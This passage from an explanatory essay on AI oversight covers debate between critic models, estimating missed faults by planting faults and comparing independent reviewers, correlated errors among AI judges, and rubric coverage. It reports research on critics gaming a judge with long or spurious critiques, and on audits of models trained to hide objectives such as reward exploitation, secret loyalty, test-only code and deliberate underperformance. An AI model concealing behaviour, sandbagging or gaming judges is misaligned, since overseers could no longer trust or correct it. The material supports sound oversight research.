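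The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, but acknowledge that short critiques may leave out explanations the judge needs. In fifty words, a critic could say that nobody tested the program on children, but perhaps not explain why scaling down an adult dose is dangerous. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

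Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training the models. A stronger model proposed an answer, the same model then acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged. In the comparison setup, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Elasky et al. scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

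| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judges who checked, no critic | Judges who checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
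| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The first change falls to 7.3 points when the judge is given a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without resolving it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

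In one of their transcripts, the critic rejected a program, claiming it would print 12 when given 3. The critic had misread the code, which prints 16, so a judge who trusted the critic without checking would have accepted a false objection.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts. This is encouraging for the medical director, since an opponent can name an omission in a single statement. But it provides little evidence about cases like the holiday debate, where the best objection has an equally good answer that the judge doesn't know.

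These scores don't separate wrong verdicts where the critic overlooked a consideration from those where it misjudged one already in the argument. The puzzles come closest to a test of omissions. Elasky and colleagues found that most errors there came from adopting the proposer's way of looking at the problem. In one transcript, the proposed grid contained two copies of the starting pattern. The critic checked the size, the colours and the first copy, briefly questioned the second, then agreed with the answer without asking how many copies there should be. The judge rejected the grid after noticing that every worked example contained exactly one copy.

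Earlier reading comprehension experiments offer indirect evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helped more when only the debaters could read the passage than when the judge could read it too. Bob similarly supplies a fact the judge lacks when he mentions the children's ward. But the debaters in those experiments knew what to look for in the passage because they had the question and the competing answers.

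People may make better judges than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker models showed no comparable improvement in most settings and became less accurate in some. A hospital that replaced its medical director as judge with a small model to save time could therefore lose much of the benefit of debate.

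### When both debaters have the same blind spot

When one model plays both sides, Alice has no hidden knowledge advantage over Bob, but both have the same gaps in knowledge. If the model never learned that newborns clear the drug slowly, neither debater will mention it. The director will hear a debate about cost and privacy that sounds just like one about a safe program.

Barnes and Christiano have a partial answer. They are mainly concerned with systems that recommend a plan they know will have bad consequences. A system can't deliberately exploit an omission it doesn't know about, so the worst kind of deception fails if a copy of the system reveals everything it knows. This is a good reason to want debate for systems that might deceive people, but debate doesn't protect the children from an honest mistake.

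A copy can also notice things that the original missed, because it has a different task. Someone making the case for adoption may never think about children, while someone rewarded for attacking it may go through the wards one by one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, models solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own but judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. When they judged wrongly, they had usually accepted a bad answer rather than invented a fault in a good one. Bob's silence is therefore weaker evidence than his objections, especially when he is a copy of Alice.

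The hospital could choose a different model as the opponent, or give Bob documents that Alice never saw, such as incident reports from children's hospitals. How much a different model helps depends on how often the two models overlook the same things, which researchers have to measure. However, one of the designers of prover-estimator debate has said that its guarantee depends on Bob knowing what Alice knows, and may fail if Alice is a very different or stronger model. An outside opponent is more likely to mention children, but less likely to follow Alice's technical argument afterward. The director could use both a copy of the system, to expose what it knows, and an outside opponent, to look for gaps in that knowledge.

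Human judges can also make systematic errors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as a problem that their protocol does not solve. Bob learns in training which objections win, so if the judges regularly dismiss worries about rare groups of patients, he will learn to stop raising them, even when they are valid. Irving and colleagues describe another way training could stop Bob from objecting. Once both debaters have become honest, neither gets any practice at pointing out faults, and a debater that starts lying again may win for a while. They note that training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages can sometimes prevent this but isn't guaranteed to.

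## Estimating what was missed from planted faults and independent reviewers

When an opponent finds nothing wrong with the dosing program, the medical director still doesn't know how much such opponents usually miss. She can estimate this without identifying any of the missed faults, either by planting faults in the work and counting how many the opponent finds, or by having several reviewers work separately and comparing their findings.

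### Planting faults

A planted fault is one that a tester deliberately puts into the work and hides from the overseer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method of planting faults to a 1972 proposal by Mills for testing software.

Suppose a tester hides 20 faults in the supplier's file. The overseer finds 18 of them, along with 27 real faults. It has found 90% of the planted faults. If it has also found 90% of the real ones, the file contained

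27 / 0.9 = 30

real faults, and the overseer has missed three. The medical director can't name the three, but she has some idea of how many there are.

Twenty planted faults is a small sample. An overseer that finds 18 of them could plausibly have a true success rate between 68% and 99%, so the file might contain between 27 and 40 real faults.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Let m be the chance that the overseer misses a fault of this kind. The chance that it finds all 20 planted faults is (1 − m)²⁰, which is 5% when m is about 14%, so a perfect score gives a 95% upper bound on m of about 14%. The overseer would have to find 59 out of 59 planted faults to lower that bound to 5%, and 299 out of 299 to lower it to 1%.

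The estimate of 30 also assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and colleagues that planted software faults are much easier to find, because testers struggle to imitate the mistakes programmers naturally make. If the overseer finds 90% of planted faults but only 60% of real ones, the 27 real faults it found are out of a total of 45, and it has missed 18 instead of three.

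Planted faults let the medical director estimate u, the chance that no question covers a serious fault, which she couldn't do by rechecking answers. The tester knows where each planted fault is and can look for a question about it. Suppose the overseer misses five of 20 faults. For four of them, it asked nothing that could have exposed the fault, and for the fifth, it asked the right question but answered it wrongly. The estimate of u is then 4/20, or 0.2. The estimate of e, the chance of a wrong answer when a question does cover the fault, is 1/16, or about 0.06.

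### How well models find planted faults

OpenAI trained models in 2022 to write critiques that help people notice flaws in a text. In 2024 it trained CriticGPT to criticise computer code, and tested it on bugs that people had inserted. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes an early experiment in which other researchers put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found seven of the errors.

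Models did worse in a larger and more recent test. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. Its own reviewing system found 27% of the errors, and a rival system running on a much larger model found 21%. An error counted as found only if the final review listed it as a weakness. In some failures, the system had noted the error in its log but left it out of the review. A hospital overseer could likewise discover the problem with children's doses but omit it from its recommendation.

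Detection rates can also vary greatly with the kind of fault. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of facts taken from documents and had a model check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 cells made wrong by swapping columns and rows. It cited page numbers in support of the swapped cells. An overall average would hide a weakness like this. If the hospital's overseer finds 18 of 20 planted faults but misses the only two about rare groups of patients, the medical director shouldn't expect it to find 90% of faults of that kind. She can calculate a separate rate for each kind, but each rate would then be based on fewer faults.

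The overseer should not know how many faults the tester has planted. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 out of 1 for reporting the right number of errors in a passage. When the prompt gave the number, that score rose to 0.99, but the score for how well the reported errors matched the real ones stayed at 0.20. Some other models found more real errors when given the number, which would also make a test misleading, because nobody can tell the overseer how many errors real work contains.

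A tester should therefore give credit only when the overseer names the actual fault. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scored models this way on long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts had checked the solutions and described the errors in the flawed ones. The best model identified the error in 40% to 87% of flawed solutions, depending on the dataset. On medical exam questions, it identified the error in 80%, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

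The 40% came from arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a computer program worked, but for faulty reasons. Human experts identified the faults in only 26% of these arguments, so part of the difficulty may come from ambiguous cases. Still, the result shows why it matters whether a test scores reasons or only verdicts. If the hospital's overseer rejects a dangerous dosing program because it costs too much, the overseer would pass a test that scores only verdicts, even though it never asked about children.

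Recchia and colleagues also gave one model, o3, the correct solutions to the science questions alongside the flawed ones. The description o3 gave of the first error then matched the experts' in 79% of cases, compared with 69% for the best result without the correct solutions. This suggests that models miss some errors they can recognise when given the correct answer.

Many faults in such tests are easier to check for than the hospital's missing question. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes several kinds of error planted in manuscripts, such as a number in the abstract changed to contradict a table, or a conclusion reversed while its supporting statements were left as they were. A careful reader can find such errors by comparing two passages. But the supplier's file doesn't discuss children at all, so it contains no passage that contradicts the program's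 doses for them.

To plant an omission, the tester could take the file of a program that passed a children's trial, delete the trial, and see whether the overseer asked about children. This is probably the most useful planted fault for the medical director, but the tester could only think of it because she already knew that a children's trial mattered.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

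Researchers can also plant a fault in a model's behaviour and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind audit of a model trained to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were rewarded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only send the models inputs and read their outputs failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

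Each human team can do the audit only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Another group of researchers therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can repeat the audit from the beginning. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, secret loyalty to a country, and praising everything that Anthropic researchers submitted. The models had also been trained not to confess.

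The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per model with each of several tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
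| Reading transcripts of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Dictating the start of the model's reply, with many different openings | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, many times over | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, many times over | 58.0% |

These rates probably overstate the auditor's ability. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour, while a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The ten guesses also helped. Against the models trained most effectively to conceal their behaviour, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

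The audits failed partly because the agent didn't think of the right question. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool for reading the model's internal activations gave the agent a strong clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

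Ready-made conversations narrowed the agent's own search. They came from 106 instructions, many about sabotage. When the agent read summaries of these conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did otherwise, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. It discovered that a model deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its success with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. A hospital that gives its overseer a standard checklist could similarly get more thorough questions about the items on the list and fewer about anything else.

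Having the model write the user's messages worked well because it gave the agent ideas that the agent lacked. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers, for example, wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. It had rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat.

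Repeating an audit mostly finds the same faults again, because the agent nearly always found some behaviours and nearly always missed others. Its average success rate was 35.5%. If that rate applied to every behaviour, ten independent attempts would find any given one almost 99% of the time. But with ordinary chat, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only one run out of 16, and at that rate ten more attempts would have about an even chance of finding it.

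### Comparing what independent reviewers find

Biologists can estimate how many animals live in an area without counting them all. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If most of the second group already have marks, the first catch must have included most of the population. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two reviewers. A fault that both find corresponds to an animal caught twice.

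Suppose reviewer A finds 20 faults in the supplier's file, reviewer B finds 15, and 12 faults are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 20 faults, or 60%. If B has also found 60% of all the faults in the file, B's 15 faults imply a total of

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together the two reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 faults, so about two remain. The medical director can use the same calculation for questions. If A and B each list the questions that could change the verdict, the director can use the overlap to estimate how many such questions neither asked.

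This method has a considerable advantage over planting faults, because it uses real faults and nobody has to know the answer in advance. But it assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy for a given reviewer to find.

Now suppose the file contains ten more faults, all about children, that neither reviewer could have noticed. A still finds 20 faults, B still finds 15, and 12 are still on both lists. The estimate is still 25, as it would be with any number of such faults. But the file now contains 35 faults, and the reviewers have missed 12 of them instead of two.

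Faults can cause this error even if reviewers sometimes find them. A file might have 20 easy faults, which each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 20 faults, and about 16.4 are on both lists. The estimated total is then about 24. The reviewers have found nearly that many between them, so the search looks almost complete even though more than 16 faults remain, nearly all of them hard.

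Reviewers with different specialties cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If A is a pharmacist and B a software tester, they may have only three faults in common, which gives an estimate of 100. Between them they might have found most of the faults, but their lists overlap little because they were looking for different things. The medical director should still prefer reviewers with different backgrounds, since her main aim is to find the faults and an overestimate will at worst make her search longer than necessary.

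### How accurate the estimates were in software inspections

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on software requirements documents with 15 to 29 known faults, including omissions as well as incorrect statements. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had each searched the documents alone, so the researchers could combine their lists to simulate every possible team of two or more. The faults were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had found later in development. Testers could also make planted faults more realistic by reinserting old mistakes.

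The estimates were usually too low. The standard estimator that makes the same assumptions as the formula above had a median error of −45% with two inspectors and −34% with three. If the hospital's estimate of 25 faults were also 45% too low, the file would contain about 45 faults, and about 22 would remain unfound instead of two. None of the six estimators was good enough with fewer than four inspectors. Some came closer on average but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high. For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator that allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

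Briand and colleagues multiplied each document's estimate by a correction factor calculated from the errors on the other documents. This brought the median error close to zero, but estimates for individual documents remained unreliable. The corrected estimate was often still too low when the original had been far too low, and it was too high when the original had been about right. The medical director would not know which of these errors to expect in her document's estimate.

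Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of faults, because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions. The estimates improved when they grouped faults by how many reviewers had found each one. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues surveyed a decade of this work in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Most of the evaluations they reviewed recommended the same estimator as Briand and colleagues, but they concluded that the field still needed practical experience with it.

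Briand and colleagues also mention a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the faults they had found, with a median error of zero. People inspecting a familiar type of document may therefore have a fair sense of how much they have missed. But the median error can be zero even when many individual guesses are far too high or too low, and an inspector's judgement is likely to be worse in an unfamiliar field.

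### Do AI reviewers overlook the same things?

AI reviewers are cheap, so a hospital that might have hired two people could use ten AI reviewers instead. The overlap method would then depend on whether different models make different mistakes. Several studies have measured this, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies.

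Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, their similarity is 0.4. Goel and colleagues grouped the models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers took accuracy into account. A hospital that chooses the most capable overseer may therefore get one that shares the dosing system's mistakes and tends to approve of its work.

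Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, k models are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra models could bring the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

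Human annotators did better on the same measure, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three datasets. The comparison favours people somewhat, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less extreme result for another panel, in which ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in a random element of their training, and at 0.24 on average between different models. A different model is therefore a better second reviewer than a near-copy, but it still shares many of the first model's errors.

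A correlation of this size can make the overlap method seriously underestimate the number of faults. Suppose the supplier's file contains 100 faults and each of two models finds 60. If their errors were independent, they would have 36 faults in common, and the estimate would be 100. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, they have about 45 in common, so the estimate falls to 79. Because the models have found about 75 faults between them, the medical director would conclude that four or five remain, when the true number is about 25. Kohli measured the correlation on a different task, so the example illustrates only the effect of a correlation that size.

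Shared errors harm the search for faults less than they harm the estimate of how many remain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice and each got fifteen attempts. Still, the medical director needs only one reviewer to mention children, provided she reads all the lists and doesn't have the reviewers vote on which questions to keep.

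A large group of reviewers can share a blind spot. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models in one comparison failed on the same 160 of about 12,000 exam questions. The models were older and weaker than today's, and a few of the questions had errors in their answer keys. If each question had been a fault in the supplier's file and each model a reviewer, all 37 reviewers would have missed the same 160 faults, and the overlap between their lists would have given no sign of them.

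These studies measured wrong answers, and models that give the same wrong answer may not omit the same questions. There is some reason to expect that they would, because writing a list of questions is an open-ended task. Kohli cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that models from different families produce strikingly similar text on such tasks.

### Faults that nobody thought of

Planted faults fall under the exception in Wentworth's argument, because the tester knows the answers in advance. She can measure how often the overseer asks the right question about the kinds of faults she planted, but even a perfect score is no evidence about faults nobody thought to plant.

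The hospital can reduce this problem by choosing testers who know different things from the overseer's designers. A children's nurse would plant faults that the designers hadn't anticipated. Incident reports from other hospitals are another good source of faults, because they describe ones that surprised somebody. The test would then cover what a wider group of people know, but it would still leave out any fault that none of them has encountered.

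The overlap method depends less on what anyone knew beforehand. If a nurse finds a fault in children's doses and the other reviewers don't, the low overlap raises the estimate of what remains, and the hospital also learns about the fault. This goes further than Wentworth's exception, and so do Collman's competing teams, as long as the teams work separately and somebody compares their results. The method fails for faults that every reviewer is certain to miss, because those faults don't affect the lists used to calculate the estimate.

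The medical director can use planted faults to check whether her reviewers are independent enough for the overlap method. Suppose she plants 20 faults and each of two reviewers misses five. If the faults are equally hard to find and the reviewers are independent, about one of the 20 should get past both. If four get past both, the reviewers share a weakness or some faults are harder than others, and either way her estimate of the number of real faults is probably too low. This check can't detect a weakness that shows up only on kinds of fault she didn't plant.

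Both methods are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the overseer misses eight of 20 planted faults, or two similar reviewers find few of the same faults, the medical director has good reason to delay adoption and keep looking. If the estimate is that only two faults remain, she should treat two as a minimum, particularly when all the reviewers are language models.

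## Comparing the questions with a rubric or reference list

An estimate that two faults remain doesn't help the medical director decide what to ask next. For that she needs a list of what matters in a dosing program, so that she can check the overseer's questions against it point by point. Researchers usually report the result of such a comparison as a share:

measured coverage = points on the list that the questions cover / all points on the list

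Suppose a hospital association's list has 30 points, and an overseer's questions cover 27 of them. Its measured coverage is 90%, and the director can add questions for the other three. But suppose the association overlooked ten more points that matter, for a total of 40. If the overseer covers all ten, its true coverage is 37 out of 40, or 92.5%. If it covers none of the ten, its true coverage is 27 out of 40, or 67.5%. The measured coverage is 90% in both cases. The lower figure is more likely if the overseer's model was trained on the same guidelines the association used to write its list.

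### Core, background and follow-up questions

A language model can write the list. Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?*, used this approach to test three commercial answer engines, which search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. They chose 200 complex questions and asked GPT-4 for around 20 subquestions to each, about 4,000 in total. GPT-4 then sorted the subquestions into three types:

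- **Core** subquestions are central to the main question, and a good answer has to deal with them.
- **Background** subquestions add helpful context but are optional.
- **Follow-up** subquestions are ones a reader might ask next, and the answer doesn't need them.

For "Are fresh or frozen vegetables healthier?", how freezing affects nutrients is a core subquestion, common freezing methods are background, and differences in cost and taste are follow-up. Finally, GPT-4 read each engine's answer and the pages it had found, and judged which subquestions they answered.

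| | You.com | Perplexity AI | Bing Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core subquestions answered | 42% | 54% | 49% |
| Background subquestions answered | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Follow-up subquestions answered | 14% | 17% | 9% |
| Core subquestions that the pages found could answer | 65% | 63% | 67% |

The engines had about 300 words per answer, so they had to leave something out. They sensibly favoured core subquestions but still missed about half of them. The last row helps explain why, since You.com found pages that could answer 65% of the core subquestions but used only about half of that material in its answers. A hospital's overseer could fail in the same two ways, by never finding the page on children or by finding it and not reporting it.

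Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. Five annotators sorted 200 subquestions, and the average annotator agreed with the majority view about 75% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority view 85% of the time after seeing some examples. Its judgements of whether a text answered a subquestion matched people's in 83% of 100 samples. In 78% of cases, core coverage also correctly predicted which of two answers people preferred, compared with 71% when GPT-4 compared the answers directly.

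These are good signs that the items on the list matter to readers, but none of the checks looked for core subquestions that GPT-4 had left out. The medical director could get 20 questions about dosing programs from a model in a minute, and one of them might well concern children. If none did, an overseer that covered all 20 would score 100% even if it never asked about children.

### Subclaims that are already in the text

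A reference list is easier to write when the wording of the task contains everything that needs checking. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) had models turn factual claims into questions. One dataset they used, WiCE, contains Wikipedia claims that its creators had already split into subclaims. For each subclaim, a judge model decided whether one question, or several together, addressed it. Questions from OpenAI's o4-mini covered 89.2% of the subclaims, and those from a smaller open model covered 87.4%.

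Even when questions cover 89% of subclaims, they can often miss part of a claim. If a claim has three subclaims and each has an independent 89% chance of coverage, the questions cover all three only about 70% of the time. The 89% figure may also overstate how good the questions are, because Roy Dipta and Ferraro adapted their prompt for writing questions from the WiCE prompt for splitting claims, and two lists produced from similar instructions tend to agree.

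Roy Dipta and Ferraro's main idea could help the hospital more than the coverage figure does. A question can presuppose something that nobody has checked, so they had a model rewrite such questions to make each assumption a question of its own. For example, asking which Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928 presupposes that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. Similarly, the overseer's question "How accurate was the program in its clinical trial?" presupposes that the trial tested the kinds of patients the hospital treats. Turning that assumption into a question would lead the overseer to check whether the trial included children.

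This rewriting had little measured benefit. On a set of biomedical claims, it raised accuracy over ordinary splitting by zero to one percentage point, depending on the prompt. On WiCE, it helped with one prompt and hurt with two, by up to 1.8 points. Roy Dipta and Ferraro didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

### Recovering the verdict from the answers

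A reviewer who knows the right verdict can also test a set of questions without a reference list. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a small model to check claims by asking and answering questions about a document. They rewarded it using seven scores, several of which rate the questions, for example by penalising overlap. Two of the seven use the verdict to test whether the questions cover enough and whether each one is needed.

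The recovery test, which they call coverage, gives a judge model the claim and the answers but not the document. If ℓ̂ is the verdict the judge reaches and ℓ\* is the correct one, then

coverage score = 1 if ℓ̂ = ℓ\*, and 0 otherwise

A judge who can't recover the right verdict from the answers is presumably missing something important.

The removal test, which they call necessity, takes away one answer at a time and asks the judge again:

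| Verdict from all the answers | Verdict without this answer | The question is | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Necessary | +1 |
| Right | Right | Redundant | +½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neutral | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Harmful | −1 |

Each set of questions gets the score of its lowest-scoring question, so useful questions can't make up for a harmful one. Roy Dipta and colleagues had first asked the judge to rate each question's relevance, but it gave almost every question about 0.9, including questions that had led to the wrong verdict.

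Anthropic's 2023 decomposition study measured whether a model's answer depended on its written steps. These tests also measure whether the steps lead to the right answer, which is closer to what the medical director needs.

The trained model reached 86.3% accuracy on nine datasets related to its training data and 69.8% on two unrelated ones, with true and false claims counting equally. Before training, it scored 83.7% and 63.7% when it gave a verdict directly, or 83.3% and 68.5% when it reasoned step by step first. When Roy Dipta and colleagues repeated the training without the recovery test or without the removal test, accuracy barely changed on the related datasets. On the unrelated ones, it fell by 3.9 points without the recovery test and by 4.8 without the removal test. This suggests that both tests help a model learn something general about choosing questions, although each comparison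 rests on a single training run and two datasets.

### The hospital's questions under both tests

Suppose the program gets children's doses wrong, so the right verdict is "don't adopt". Suppose also that the judge follows the hospital's rule and recommends adoption whenever all the answers it sees are satisfactory. The tests then give these results for the overseer's five questions, and for a longer list that includes children's doses:

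| | Five questions | Six questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict from all the answers | Adopt | Don't adopt |
| Recovery test | 0 | 1 |
| Removing the question about cost | Still "adopt", so neutral (0) | Still "don't adopt", so redundant (+½) |
| Removing the question about children | Not on the list | Changes to "adopt", so necessary (+1) |
| Removal score for the whole set | 0 | +½ |

The recovery test reveals that a question is missing, but only because the example supplied the right verdict. The medical director doesn't know the right verdict, which is why she is using an overseer. The removal test can't reveal the missing question, because there is no answer about children to remove.

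Comparing the overseer's verdict with a known correct one doesn't always expose the missing question either. If the program doses children correctly, the five satisfactory answers lead to the right verdict, "adopt", and the overseer passes without asking about children. If the program doses children wrongly but also costs far too much, the answer about cost leads to "don't adopt", and the overseer passes again. The test reveals the missing question only when the children's doses are the sole reason to reject the program.

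A recovery test can also fail because the model answers a sensible question incorrectly. In one of Roy Dipta and colleagues' examples, the model was checking a claim that three of the five highest-earning golfers on a tour were American. It asked sensible questions but counted three Americans where the table listed four, so its verdict was wrong. A longer list of questions would not necessarily have helped.

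Roy Dipta and colleagues have a version of the method for unlabelled claims. The model checks each claim eight times, and the majority verdict is treated as correct. This works well when most attempts are right. With only a tenth of the training claims labelled, accuracy was 84.6% on the related datasets and 69.7% on the unrelated ones. But if seven of eight overseers overlooked the children and recommended adoption, they would score 1, and the one that considered the children would score 0. Training would then discourage it from asking about them.

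The medical director can also run the removal test in reverse, by adding the answer to a new question to the overseer's five answers and checking whether the verdict changes. If a correct answer changes the verdict, the question was missing by definition, so she doesn't need to know the right verdict beforehand. She could test all 20 questions on GPT-4's list this way, but she can't test the question about children until someone or something has thought of it.

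### How physicians wrote and checked HealthBench

Experts, rather than a model, can write the list. In *RubricBench*, models judged responses much more accurately with rubrics written by people than with rubrics they generated themselves. HealthBench, which OpenAI built to test models on medical conversations, is one of the largest collections of expert rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

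Each criterion in a HealthBench rubric states something a response should or shouldn't do and carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A grader marks it as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, graded 3,474 summaries with these rubrics. Each summary had between 2 and 48 criteria, and half had 12 or fewer. Physicians had tailored 85% of the criteria to the particular conversation. The rest came from 34 "consensus criteria" shared by many conversations, such as one about emergency referrals.

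Physicians also graded 29,511 responses against the consensus criteria, giving 60,896 grades. Researchers can compare a model's grades with these to see whether it applies the criteria as a physician would. In the hospital's terms, this comparison measures e, the chance of a wrong answer to a question the overseer did ask. The physicians often disagreed, and the reasons are mostly unclear. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a statistical model that took account of the physician and the criterion left 81.8% of the variation in their grades unexplained.

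Other researchers have checked whether criteria like these are medically sound. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related test, with clinical guidelines. It set aside 150 that covered non-medical matters such as formatting. Of the other 985, the guidelines directly supported 881, or 89%, and contradicted 28. Most of the clinicians' criteria are therefore well founded. But the comparison started from the criteria, so it could not show whether they left out anything important in the guidelines.

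Researchers can find omissions only by starting from the guideline and looking for its contents in the rubric. *GAPS* (2025), which criticises HealthBench for having no formal link to medical evidence, generates its rubrics from guidelines. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) has a model draft a rubric and compare it with a source text. The model must add a criterion for every key fact that the draft lacks, then merge criteria if there are more than 20. The hospital could use the same method to check for missing questions. It would find the question about children if the source were a guide to prescribing for children, but not if the source were the supplier's file.

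### Errors that leave the score unchanged

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring with medical rubrics picks up serious errors. OpenAI's o3 wrote answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. Another model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and omitted safety steps. The model that inserted them did not see the rubric, so it couldn't deliberately choose errors that the rubric missed or covered. Finally, a grader scored both versions of each answer against the same rubric.

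The scores often stayed the same when an answer contained an error. In the paper's opening example, the grader gives indistinguishable scores to an answer with a safe instruction and one with a dose a hundred times too high. Rubrics worked best when they named specific facts to check, and less well for errors their writers had not anticipated.

Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, read 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Some of the errors may have been harmless, but there were still many serious ones for the rubrics to detect. However, the two reviewers agreed on only 81 of the 117 pairs.

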